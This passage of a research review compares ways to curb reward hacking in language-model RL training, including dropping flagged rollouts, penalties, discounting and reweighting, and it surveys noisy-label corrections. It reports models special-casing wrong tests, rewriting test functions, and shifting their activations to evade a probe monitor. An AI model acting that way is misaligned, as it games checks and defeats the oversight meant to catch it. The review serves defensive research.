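A supervised fine-tuning experiment from 2025 produced a stronger version of the same effect. GPT-4o-mini received short programming problems, each with test cases, one of which was wrong, so a solution could pass them all only by treating that input as a special case. With a system prompt encouraging the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, 28 percent of its responses special-cased the input. The experimenters sampled ten responses per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks with a judge model and by hand, which left 146 examples. They then fine-tuned the model on these examples with the system prompt removed.

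On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than before fine-tuning, and nearly as often as a model trained only on hacks with the system prompt left in. The likely cause is the reasoning written before each answer. Half of the honest responses mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, and 32 percent stated an intention to pass them. Training on this reasoning without the prompt that elicited it probably taught the model to reason the same way without being prompted.

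This result only partly applies to ordinary dropping, because a trainer who drops hacks during reinforcement learning normally computes the update with the same prompt that produced the rollouts. When the experiment's control condition did this, using the same filtered data and keeping the system prompt, hacking fell. The altered training also reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with, but it always left more hacking than the control did.

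The mechanism could still matter for dropping flagged rollouts when a model reasons before it answers. If the model considers cheating and then solves the problem honestly, the rollout will pass any filter that checks only the answer, and the update will reinforce the reasoning about cheating along with the solution. The experimenters did not repeat the training without the reasoning, so its role is inferred. The mechanism also can't explain the leak in *Steering RL Training*, where Qwen3-4B answered without a reasoning stage.

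### How each treatment failed with imperfect detectors

The gap between dropping flagged rollouts and penalising them widened with less accurate detectors. With the probe, one of the three dropping runs learned to hack, and none of the three penalty runs did. The judge caught 85 to 95 percent of hacks but was right only about half the time overall, so it must have flagged a large share of honest rollouts. Two of the three dropping runs that used it learned to hack. Across all five detectors, hacking exceeded 20 percent in 4 of 15 dropping runs and 1 of 15 penalty runs.

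Most runs ended with either almost no hacking or a hacking rate between 40 and 60 percent, so averages can mislead. The penalty with the 90 percent accurate detector produced an average hacking rate of 15 percent, but this came from one run with heavy hacking and two with almost none.

*Steering RL Training* identifies a typical failure for each treatment. When flagged rollouts are dropped, it is *over-screening*, in which the detector flags so many rollouts that the few hacks it misses make up most of those left. In one run with the probe, the flagged share rose above 50 percent and hacks came to make up the vast majority of each update. In a run with the judge, responses grew to over 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge was less accurate. The judge began flagging nearly everything, and the rollouts it didn't flag were almost all hacks. Because Adam rescales small gradients, an update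 from a handful of rollouts can move the model about as far as one from a full batch.

False positives make dropping weaker even before it reaches this extreme. If the detector has recall R and false positive rate F, and its errors are random, dropping keeps a fraction 1 − R of the hacks and 1 − F of everything else. Relative to the other rollouts, the average hack then has a weight of

(1 − R)/(1 − F)

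The average weight of a hack relative to an honest rollout is 0.11 with the 90 percent accurate detector and 0.43 with the 70 percent one. A detector that catches 90 percent of hacks but also flags half of the honest rollouts gives 0.2, twice the weight it would give without false positives. Dropping rollouts with a detector that errs at random therefore has the same average effect on hacks as giving them a partial weight, but with more noise. This makes these runs indirect evidence about gradient weighting, though they provide little evidence about how it handles doubtful cases, because the random errors fell on clear and doubtful cases alike.

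The failure typical of penalties is the *insufficient penalty*. In the penalty run that broke out, the detector was 90 percent accurate. A hack that it caught kept only the format reward of 0.5, and a hack that it missed earned the full 3.5. The average hack therefore earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

which is more than the 0.5 that an ordinary wrong answer earned. Once hacks reached about 20 percent of the batch, training kept reinforcing them even though the detector stayed accurate. The experimenters suggest that a penalty of 4.0 would have prevented this by lowering the average to −0.1. By the same arithmetic, anything above 3.33 would make hacking worse than failing. A penalty that large has its own cost, because an honest solution that the detector wrongly flags would then score below a wrong answer.

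Whether a hack pays also depends on how often honest attempts succeed. If the honest success rate on a prompt is p, an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3p − 3F on average under the original penalty, and a hack earns 3.5 − 3R. The hack comes out ahead when

p < 1 − R + F

With the 90 percent accurate detector, hacking earns more reward on average than an honest attempt on any problem the model solves less than 20 percent of the time. The untrained Qwen3-4B solved about 20 percent of the training problems, so its success rate on many of them must have been below that threshold. This helps explain why easier problems reduced hacking in the follow-up. Without any detector, all ten runs on the standard problems learned to hack, but only six of ten did on an easier set, where the model initially solved 49 percent of the problems.

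With the 70 percent accurate detector, the cutoff rises to 60 percent, so hacking should have increased expected reward on most problems. Yet hacking did not become widespread in any of the three penalty runs with that detector. The formula gives only the direction in which training pushes the model. A run also has to sample enough hacks early on for this to have an effect, and over 200 steps that is partly luck.

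One advantage of dropping flagged responses was that models solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than with a penalty, after adjusting for the detector's accuracy (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). The experimenters attribute this to GRPO spreading a penalty over the whole response. When the detector wrongly flags an honest solution, a penalty discourages the good code in it, whereas dropping only wastes the sample.

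Three runs per condition are too few to establish the ranking on hacking. Fisher's exact test gives about a one-in-three chance of a split of breakouts at least as uneven as 4 to 1 if both treatments were equally good. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a workshop paper from the same project, also lists variability across runs as a main difficulty. An independent researcher reproduced the emergence of hacking with the released code, partly by mixing in responses from a model that already hacked. Another ran the code without any intervention and at first saw almost no hacking. Neither repeated the comparison of treatments.

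### Ten runs per condition

Penalties worked less well in the follow-up study, which used ten runs per condition and twice as many training steps. With its standard probe and judge, a penalty failed to stop hacking in most runs. After training, coding ability was only slightly higher than the untrained model's with the judge, and slightly lower with the probe.

The results may differ from those of 2025 largely because of the detectors. The earlier probe was trained on examples of the same loophole it had to detect, while the follow-up's standard probe was trained on other datasets, as it would have to be if a developer didn't know in advance which hack the model would find. When the experimenters trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs and used it for a penalty, hacking again stayed suppressed. A penalty may therefore be much less effective against an unknown hack than a known one.

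*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* also compared three ways of using the same detectors: a penalty proportional to the suspicion score, a fixed penalty for samples above a threshold, and dropping samples above a threshold. The proportional penalty is close to reward discounting. For a correct answer with suspicion score s, subtracting 3s from the correctness reward of 3 leaves 3(1 − s), the same as discounting that reward by s. Wrong answers earn no correctness reward, so discounting it changes nothing, but the penalty still lowers the total for a suspicious wrong answer.

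To compare these setups, the experimenters measured the size of the detector's penalties relative to the rest of the reward in the first 20 steps. Fewer runs learned to hack when this ratio was larger (r = −0.65). When penalties were small or rarely applied, the model learned the hack anyway. But larger penalties from a probe also correlated, more weakly, with larger shifts in the model's internal activations that lowered the probe's suspicion scores (r = −0.24).

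The proportional penalty failed in a new way when the experimenters doubled its weight. In 40 percent of those runs, the model almost entirely stopped producing correct solutions and settled on wrong answers with low suspicion scores. This is understandable because, with penalties of up to 6 points, lowering the suspicion score by 0.5 earns as much as solving the problem and may be easier when the problem is hard. A penalty that varies with the suspicion score gives the model a reason to lower that score on every rollout, including honest ones well below any threshold.

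Dropping the rollouts flagged by a probe did not shift the activations. Some of these runs still learned to hack, using kinds of hacks the probe had missed from the start. When the judge flagged the rollouts, dropping them showed no benefit over a penalty. The paper recommends dropping over penalties when the detector is a probe, mainly to keep the probe usable, which helps explain why the recommendation seems to contradict the 2025 result. A developer who cares only about the hacking rate in the current run could reasonably choose differently.

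The recommendation held up in one of two further tests. In the medical chat task, where the hack is to agree with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, the experimenters combined dropping with easier problems and a lower detector threshold. Hacking fell 22.4 percentage points below the level without a detector, while performance fell by 1.2. A plain penalty from the same kind of probe had not reduced hacking, and dropping contributed to the improvement. In the biography task, where the hack is to invent facts, the same combination reduced hacking by only 9 points, and dropping did slightly worse than a penalty. The probe caught only about 30 percent of the hacks that emerged there, so neither treatment could act on most of them.

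### A discount large enough to be a penalty

The best-known test of a graded treatment is the method in *From Rebound to Remedy*, called Advantage Modification. Two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, could rewrite the test function on LeetCode problems, with the same rewards of 3 for passing and 0.5 for code that compiles. For each rollout, the method projects the model's activations onto the shortcut direction and computes z, the number of standard deviations by which the result exceeds the group average. If z is positive, it changes the reward to

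r′ = r(1 − α·σ(z))

where σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at z = 0 toward 1. Rollouts at or below the average keep their full reward. Despite its name, the method changes the reward before GRPO computes the advantages, so it belongs with reward discounting. A second version subtracts αz instead.

The results for Phi-4-mini, with α = 2 for both versions, were:

| Treatment during training | Hacking rate | LeetCode problems solved with the loophole closed |
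|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Remove the shortcut direction while generating | 72.3% | 6.1% |
| Subtract αz from the reward | 64.8% | 4.2% |
| Penalty from a judge model | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Multiply the reward by 1 − α·σ(z) | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| None, but without the loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% |

The multiplicative version also did best on Llama-3.2-3B, where hacking fell from 78.9 to 15.1 percent, and on two Qwen3 models, where it fell from above 75 percent to below 20. Gupta and Joshi summarize the method as discounting, but this is misleading at α = 2, where the penalty is larger than the reward. For any positive z, σ(z) is above 0.5, so the multiplier 1 − 2σ(z) is negative. A hack with z = 1 would go from +3.5 to −1.6, well below the 0.5 that a failed attempt earns.

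The paper also tried α = 1, which puts the multiplier between 0 and 0.5 and so cuts the reward of suspicious rollouts by at least half. The hacking rate was 84.0 percent, so the discount did little to prevent hacking in this setting.

The way GRPO computes advantages may explain this. With α = 1, a hack with z = 1 still gets a reward of 0.94, more than a failure gets. If no rollout for a prompt succeeds honestly, dividing by the standard deviation can then cancel the discount, as in the previous section. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) derives the same result for a reward channel that a trainer tries to down-weight, and adds that such groups dominate when genuine success is rare. It was rare here, since Phi-4-mini solved only 15.2 percent of the test problems even after training without the loophole.

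The size of the penalty may also explain why multiplying worked better than subtracting. *From Rebound to Remedy* attributes the better result to the multiplicative penalty concentrating on high-reward rollouts. But at z = 1, the multiplicative penalty removes 5.1 points from a hack, while the subtractive one removes 2, leaving the hack with 1.5 points, which is still more than a failure gets. The experiment doesn't show whether the form matters when both penalties remove the same amount.

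Because rollouts are scored relative to their group, roughly half have below-average scores and keep their full reward even when every rollout on a prompt is a hack. This makes the method better suited to preventing hacking than to reversing it. When every rollout is honest, roughly half of the successes still lose all their reward. This didn't seem to slow learning much for Phi-4-mini, which solved 15.0 percent of test problems when it trained with the method and no loophole, compared with 15.2 percent without the method. The reported hacking rates come without a measure of spread across runs, so it's hard to know how stable they are.

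The closest test of gradient weighting itself is a simulation in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Its method, SignCert-PO, gives response k a weight of 1 − ε/Δₖ, where Δₖ measures how robust the sign of the response's advantage is to errors in the reward model. The simulated policy chose among a small number of responses, and the hacks had the highest advantages under the flawed reward. Ordinary Dr. GRPO converged on the hacks. A single penalty on the whole objective helped only somewhat, even at the best of 20 strengths. SignCert-PO reached the highest true reward because it gave the hacks small weights. So gradient weighting can change what training converges on when the weights separate hacks from good responses well, but the simulation didn't compare it with dropping suspicious responses.

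### Soft votes and hard filters

In an experiment on a different problem, using a weak signal to weight samples worked better than using it to discard them. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on mathematics questions without an answer key. In the original version of this method, the model samples many solutions, the most common answer becomes the label, and every solution that matches it is rewarded. If that answer is wrong, training reinforces the mistake.

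The method adds a small language model that turns each solution into a Python program, runs it, and checks whether the output matches the solution's answer. A solution that passes gets ω votes, and every other solution gets one. When ω = 1, this is ordinary majority voting. As ω grows without limit, the vote becomes a hard filter that counts only the solutions that passed.

The method beat majority voting in all 15 combinations of five models and three sets of questions. The largest relative gain was on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score rose from 15.8 to 20.8 percent with a weight of ω = 5. The check itself was poor, with an overall accuracy of about 73 to 75 percent. By Gupta and Joshi's summary, only 25 to 39 percent of the solutions it confirmed were correct. The exact weight mattered little, as results with ω = 2 were within 0.4 points of those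 with ω = 5. Hard filtering was less reliable and lost part of the gain.

A hard filter like this can discard a lot of good evidence because of one error. Suppose 30 of 64 solutions agree on the right answer, but the check confirms none of them and wrongly confirms one solution with a different answer. The filter then makes that wrong answer the label. If confirmed solutions are instead weighted by ω = 5, the wrong answer gets 5 votes and the right answer wins with 30.

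This supports keeping uncertain rollouts when the aim is to estimate the correct reward, but it is much weaker evidence about gradient weights. The votes only determine which answer counts as correct, and every rollout still enters the update at its ordinary weight. Errors can also cancel out when a vote pools many solutions, whereas a gradient weight acts on each rollout separately, so other rollouts can't correct for a hack that the check misses. The check's errors were also mostly noise in translating solutions into code. Liao and colleagues did not study a model that had learned to produce solutions the check would wrongly confirm.

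### The comparison nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have compared all four treatments of the rollouts in one detector's gray zone: keeping them, weighting their gradients, discounting their rewards and dropping them. More generally, Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested defenses against exploitable errors within reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

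The follow-up by Wong, Engels and Nanda comes closest to a direct comparison, since it tested a proportional penalty, a fixed penalty and dropping with the same detectors. But it didn't test gradient weighting, and it reported results for whole runs. Its usual threshold flagged about 5 percent of honest validation examples, so many doubtful rollouts fell below it and kept their full reward under both the fixed penalty and dropping.

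The same study tested thresholds at which the probe flagged 1, 5 or 10 percent of honest examples. Lower thresholds, which meant that more doubtful rollouts were treated, reduced hacking more. In the biography task, the judge suppressed hacking only with both a lower threshold and a more capable judge model. The experiments didn't test a milder treatment for rollouts near the threshold.

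## What does research on mislabelled data say about dropping, reweighting and correcting?

Researchers in supervised learning studied a similar problem long before anyone trained language models with reinforcement learning. Some of the labels used to train an image classifier are wrong, and nobody knows which. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) divides the remedies into sample selection, sample reweighting and label correction, which roughly correspond to dropping a rollout, weighting its gradient and changing its reward. The older methods are known to work under fairly exact conditions, several of which don't hold in reinforcement learning.

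### Dropping examples with a high loss

A neural network trained on partly wrong labels tends to learn the patterns that many examples share before it memorizes the exceptions, so for a while mislabelled examples have a higher loss than most others. Co-teaching (Han et al., 2018) uses this difference to filter the data while training two networks side by side. Each network picks the examples in a batch on which its own loss is lowest, and the other network learns only from those. The share of examples kept starts at 100 percent and falls over the first epochs to the estimated share of correct labels. The networks swap selections because a network that trained on its own choices would reinforce its existing mistakes.

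Later methods often keep part of what Co-teaching discards. DivideMix (2020) splits the data by loss and discards only the labels of the suspicious examples, so the network still learns from their images through semi-supervised training. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization for Meta Label Correction in Noisy Label Learning* (2026) still divides current methods into sample selection and label correction, though many now combine the two.

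Selecting samples by loss has done badly in reinforcement learning. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 800 mathematics problems, half of which had a wrong answer key taken from the model's own mistakes. Without filtering, the trained model averaged 35.5 percent on six benchmarks. Keeping only low-loss problems lowered the average to 18.1 percent, below the untrained model's 24.8, while keeping a random selection gave 34.8. In GRPO the loss is often small because all rollouts on a problem got the same reward, so this filter favored problems from which the model could learn little. The result is not evidence against dropping samples by suspicion score, which comes from a separate detector, but it shows that the effect of dropping samples depends heavily on the criterion.

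### Weights, and when they stop mattering

Reweighting methods differ mainly in where the weights come from. Ren and colleagues (2018) start with a small set of examples with trusted labels. For each training example, they calculate how a tiny update on that example would change the loss on the trusted set. The weight is proportional to the reduction in loss, or zero if the loss would rise. An example's weight therefore depends on how well its gradient aligns with the gradient of the trusted examples. A trainer with some audited rollouts could compute the same kind of weights, but would have to compare gradients for every rollout.

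Liu and Tao (2016) calculate the weight from error rates instead. Let ρ⁺ be the probability that a truly negative example carries a positive label, let ρ⁻ be the probability of the opposite error, and let a be the share of positive labels among examples that look like this one. A positive label then gets the weight

(a − ρ⁺) / [(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) a]

If 15 percent of true negatives are mislabelled as positive (ρ⁺ = 0.15) and 5 percent of true positives are mislabelled as negative (ρ⁻ = 0.05), a positive label gets a weight of 0.91 where 55 percent of similar examples are labelled positive. The weight falls to 0.26 where only 19 percent are, because most of those positive labels are errors.

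By Bayes' rule, the weight equals (1 − s)/(1 − ρ⁻), where s is the probability that the positive label is wrong. Liu and Tao's weights are meant to match, on average, the update that correct labels would give. Scaling a rollout's reward differs from scaling its gradient only when there is a baseline, which supervised learning lacks. In policy-gradient training with a group baseline, multiplying a suspicious rollout's reward by 1 − s before subtracting the baseline comes closer to the intended update than multiplying its advantage by 1 − s, because (1 − s)r is the expected true reward of an accepted rollout. Multiplying the advantage biases the update by also shrinking the baseline's share of it. This line of work therefore supports reward discounting more than gradient weighting.

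Weights can also lose their effect during training. In *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019), Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton trained deep networks with much larger weights on some classes than on others. The weights changed the networks' predictions early in training, but the difference shrank over successive epochs. This is probably because a large network can fit every training example and then keep lowering its loss by widening its margins. An example with a large margin m has a loss of about e^(−m). Multiplying that loss by a weight of 0.1 is equivalent to adding 2.3 to the margin, which matters less as m grows.

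Reweighting has less effect when a network can separate all the training data and sees the same examples many times. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, and batch normalization restored some of the effect, while dropout did not. A weight of exactly zero is an exception because the example contributes no gradient, so the network never fits it.

Reinforcement learning with fresh rollouts does not meet these conditions, so the finding doesn't transfer directly. But the term that keeps a policy near its reference model acts similarly to L2 regularization, because the weighted loss has to be balanced against it.

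### Correcting for known error rates

Loss correction keeps every example and changes the loss so that labelling errors cancel on average. Natarajan and colleagues (2013) showed how to do this when ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are known and the same for all examples of a class. The trainer replaces the ordinary loss ℓ with

ℓ̃(positive) = [(1 − ρ⁺) ℓ(positive) − ρ⁻ ℓ(negative)] / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

ℓ̃(negative) = [(1 − ρ⁻) ℓ(negative) − ρ⁺ ℓ(positive)] / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

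Suppose the rates are again 0.15 and 0.05, and a network gives an example a 0.9 probability of being positive. Its log loss is 0.105 if the label is positive and 2.303 if the label is negative. The corrected losses are −0.032 and 2.715. A truly positive example carries the right label 95 percent of the time, so its average corrected loss is

0.95 × (−0.032) + 0.05 × 2.715 = 0.105

which is the loss it would have with the right label. The method never finds out which labels are wrong. It also makes training noisier, since dividing by 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ magnifies every loss when errors are common.

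Patrini and colleagues (2017) extended this to many classes and called it *backward* correction. Their alternative, *forward* correction, adjusts the prediction instead of the loss, which avoids the division. The network's 0.9 becomes 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.87, the probability of seeing a positive label, and the loss compares that probability with the label. *TMLC-Net* (2025) still gives both as examples of the family.

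### Chow's rule for uncertain cases

This research doesn't settle what to do with a single ambiguous case. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the best policy for character-recognition machines that could decline to read a letter. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and d for declining, the machine should decline whenever its best guess has a probability above d of being wrong.

The costs need not be equal. Let c_h be the cost of keeping a hack, c_p the cost of punishing an honest rollout, and d the cost of setting a rollout aside. Keeping a rollout with a calibrated suspicion score s then has an expected cost of s·c_h, and punishing it has an expected cost of (1 − s)c_p. Setting it aside is cheapest when

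d/c_h < s < 1 − d/c_p

With c_h = c_p = 1 and d = 0.2, the trainer should set aside rollouts with scores between 0.2 and 0.8. If a hack does four times as much damage, the range starts at 0.05. Chow's rule thus sets this range by how much harm mistakes do, so it may differ from the range where the detector performs poorly.

The rule never needs partial weights if harm is proportional to weight. Giving a rollout weight w and discarding the rest does a total harm of w·s·c_h + (1 − w)d. This is linear in w, so a weight of 0 or 1 is always at least as good as any weight in between. An argument for a weight of 0.5 therefore needs harm to be nonlinear in weight. That could happen because hacks reinforce further hacks, which can make a second hack in the batch more harmful than the first, or because training on fewer rollouts adds sampling noise.

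### Random errors scale the signal

The quantity 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ is also the factor by which a checker's random errors shrink the reward gap between right and wrong responses, with ρ⁺ again the rate of wrong acceptances and ρ⁻ the rate of wrong rejections. If r* is the reward a response deserves and r̃ the reward the checker gives, both 0 or 1, then on average

E[r̃ | r*] = ρ⁺ + J r*, where J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

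The constant ρ⁺ raises the group baseline and the rewards equally, so it cancels out, and the average advantages in Dr. GRPO are J times what a perfect checker would give. Statisticians call J *Youden's index*. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that guesses at random, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. For that case, El Mansouri and colleagues derive a scaling factor of J times the ratio of the clean standard deviation to the noisy one. With error rates of 0.15 and 0.05, J is 0.8. The factor is then 0.80 on a prompt the policy solves half the time, but 0.44 on a prompt it solves 5 percent of the time. Random errors therefore weaken the signal most on hard prompts.

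*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) tested the role of J by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the checker's verdicts at random. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
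| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Accuracy rose whenever J was positive, barely moved at zero, and collapsed just below zero. In the two rows with J = 0.3, wrongly accepting programs did more harm than wrongly rejecting them. Dividing by the standard deviation can explain this. On a problem solved 12.8 percent of the time, the formula gives right programs an average advantage 1.56 higher than wrong ones when all the errors are rejections, but only 0.68 higher when they are all acceptances. Rad and colleagues also derive that training should converge faster near the end with a checker that never rejects right answers, but these runs stopped far short of that point.

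A detector combined with a penalty changes J. Suppose the detector flags a share R of wrongly accepted responses and a share F of rightly accepted ones, and a flag cancels the reward. Then ρ⁺ falls to (1 − R)ρ⁺, ρ⁻ rises to ρ⁻ + F(1 − ρ⁻), and J changes by

Rρ⁺ − F(1 − ρ⁻)

For the checker with J = 0.8, a detector with R = 0.9 and a false positive rate of F = 0.035 raises J to 0.90. With F = 0.35, J falls to 0.60, so the trainer would be better off without the detector. The detector breaks even when F is about 0.14, or much lower if wrongly accepted responses are rare. These results hold only if the detector's errors are as random as the checker's.

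### Applying the corrections to rewards

El Mansouri and colleagues applied Natarajan's correction to GRPO in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. The corrected reward is (r̃ − ρ⁺)/J, where r̃ is the observed reward, ρ⁺ is the rate at which wrong responses are accepted, and J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. If 15% of wrong responses are accepted and 5% of right ones are rejected, an accepted response gets 1.0625 and a rejected one gets −0.1875. The corrected reward then averages 1 for right responses and 0 for wrong ones. Standard GRPO's normalization would cancel this change, so the method instead divides by an estimate of the standard deviation of the clean rewards.

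Reward models served as checkers, and their error rates were estimated on a fifth of the training data. The largest gain was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where Llama-3.2-1B went from 52.5 to 59.2 percent. On the programming problems of APPS, Qwen3-0.6B improved from 9.0 to 10.5 percent and Llama-3.2-1B by only 0.1 points. The reward model for code accepted 53 percent of wrong programs and rejected 23 percent of right ones, so J, which is one minus the two error rates, was 0.24.

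Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. The paper reports standard GRPO runs that use the corrected reward without the new divisor. By the paper's own algebra, this gives the same update as no correction, yet one pair of these equivalent runs ended at 76.5 and 72.8 percent. If runs with identical updates can finish 3.7 points apart, improvements of about two points, such as those for Qwen3-0.6B with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, are hard to interpret.

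If all prompts share one pair of error rates, the correction simply divides Dr. GRPO's advantages by J. Adam cancels most of the effect of a constant factor, so the correction mainly increases the weight of the reward relative to the term that keeps the policy near its reference model. Multiplying that term's coefficient by J would give nearly the same result.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adapted both the backward and forward corrections. Their forward version needs only ρ⁻. For example, it can multiply the gradient of accepted responses by ρ⁻ and that of rejected responses by −(1 − ρ⁻). The weights then average zero for right responses and −J for wrong ones, so the expected update has the same direction as it would without checker errors. ρ⁻ is also the easier rate to measure, since the trainer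 can send a sample of rejected responses to a second checker. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker rejected right answers because of their format, this correction reached 31.2 points, against 20.4 without it. With real checkers, the gains over a rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

### Wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes

Both corrections assume that the checker errs at the same rate on all wrong answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the forward correction where this assumption is false. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems whose answer keys contained wrong answers from the model itself. With half the keys wrong, the correction gave no consistent improvement over plain GRPO, even with the true error rates. Four other variants of GRPO did no better, including one that drops every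 group with identical rewards. All five stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data.

A correction based on average error rates fails when a problem's answer key holds the wrong answer the model gives most often. The checker always accepts that answer and rejects the right one, yet the correction treats the problem like any other. It can make the update larger or smaller, but the update still pushes the model toward the wrong answer. Zhu and Kang found that the model earned 149 percent more reward on fully wrong keys than on clean ones, because it already tended to give those answers.

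The same problem appeared with ordinary human errors. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 62 percent of them. Training on the corrected version raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models. Models trained on the original version with the forward correction still trailed by 5.1 to 16.3 points.

Yang and colleagues had more success replacing labels. Their method tracks the model's most common answer to each problem over several epochs. If that answer grows more common and stays the same, it replaces the answer key. When half the keys were wrong in ways that matched the model's own mistakes, the method raised the average score from 35.5 to 41.9 percent. This works because training on correctly labelled problems also improves the model on mislabelled ones. Early in training, the most common answer became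 correct on over 60 percent of problems, while only half the keys were correct.

Treating a suspected hack this way would be risky. A hack that spreads through the policy also becomes more common and stays the same, so it would look like a right answer by those two criteria.

### How much random noise can training tolerate?

Training can work despite a lot of random error. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40 percent of questions, so that wrong answers earned the reward. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9 percent with correct rewards. When rewards were reversed for 50 percent of questions, where J is zero, it learned nothing. Unlike a bad answer key, a reversed reward favors all wrong answers equally, so it doesn't reinforce any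 particular mistake much. This probably explains most of the difference from Zhu and Kang's result.

The damage also depends on whether errors hit whole groups or single rollouts. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarize, found a loss of less than 2 points when they flipped the rewards of up to 15 percent of groups, but a loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points when they flipped 10 percent of individual rewards. If all eight rollouts on a prompt fail, flipping the whole group still leaves all eight rewards equal, so the gradient is zero. If each reward instead has an independent 10 percent chance of being flipped, at least one failure is rewarded 57 percent of the time. When exactly one is, GRPO assigns it an advantage of +2.65.

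Other results are less encouraging and vary greatly between models. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' setup with only 30 percent of questions reversed, where J is still 0.4. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, random errors with ρ⁺ = 0.3 and ρ⁻ = 0.4 lowered Qwen3-4B's score on a mathematics benchmark from 52.2 to 24.9 percent, but lowered Llama-3.2-3B's by only 0.2 points. J was the same for both models, so it can't explain the difference.

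Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that noise with a positive J slows learning but doesn't change where it ends. Their own runs were too short to check this. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested it on two small Qwen2.5 models and found that the accuracy gap persisted when the trainer sampled many more rollouts per prompt. This only partly refutes the prediction, because extra rollouts make each update less random but don't stop J from shrinking the average update. The prediction also assumes no reference term, and with one, noise lowers the accuracy at which training settles. On a fixed training budget, noise reduces accuracy whether it slows learning or lowers that final level.

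Evidence also conflicts on wrong labels drawn from the model's own errors. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced answer keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer and found performance close to clean training in most settings with up to 30 percent of keys wrong. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points with 10 percent wrong, which could also count as close. Yang and colleagues saw a larger effect using only 800 problems. With 10 percent of keys wrong, the average score was 38.2 percent when the wrong keys were answers the model could produce, and 44.5 percent when they were answers it would never produce.

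Some claims that training tolerates noise are too optimistic because of two problems with the data. Zhu and Kang rechecked a dataset that earlier work had treated as entirely wrong and found that at least 16 percent of its answers were right. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, although the model should learn nothing at J = 0. The model could reconstruct over half of the benchmark's problems from the first 60 percent of their text, so it had probably seen them before. When almost any reward improves a score, a small loss under noisy rewards is weak evidence that training is robust.

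### What changes when the model generates its own data

Training doesn't change a mislabelled image, but a policy generates each batch after learning from the last one, so the errors a trainer measures today may not be the errors it faces later. Yang and colleagues distinguish wrong answer keys that the policy never matches, which only waste rollouts, from those it can match, which get reinforced. Similarly, a detector's mistakes become exploitable if the policy learns to produce whatever triggers them.

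Some repeatable errors do not grow in this way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied three model families trained with weak test suites that accepted some incorrect programs. The share of wrongly accepted programs stayed flat in two families and fell in the third. Nearly half of the wrongly given reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that could have been identified in advance by inspecting the tests. An average error rate would not have shown this concentration.

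A checker's error rates can also change during training, but noise-corrected GRPO estimates them only once, before training starts. Half of its calibration examples are right answers that the experimenters altered to make them wrong, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without reference answers that recognized 68 percent of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17 percent of those from strong ones. That measurement comes from outside reinforcement learning, but a checker could similarly miss more wrong answers as a policy improves during training. A correction based on the initial rates would then use too high a J.

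Low-loss selection favors easy examples, as *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* observes, because a correctly labelled but difficult example also has a high loss. Researchers are still working on distinguishing difficult examples from mislabelled ones, and *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) proposes a method for doing so. The problem is more serious in reinforcement learning. An image classifier that loses some difficult images usually has thousands of others, but on a hard prompt, the one genuine success among eight rollouts may be all the policy has to learn from, and it may also look unusual enough for a detector to flag it.

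## What does research on uncertain reward models and robust reinforcement learning say?

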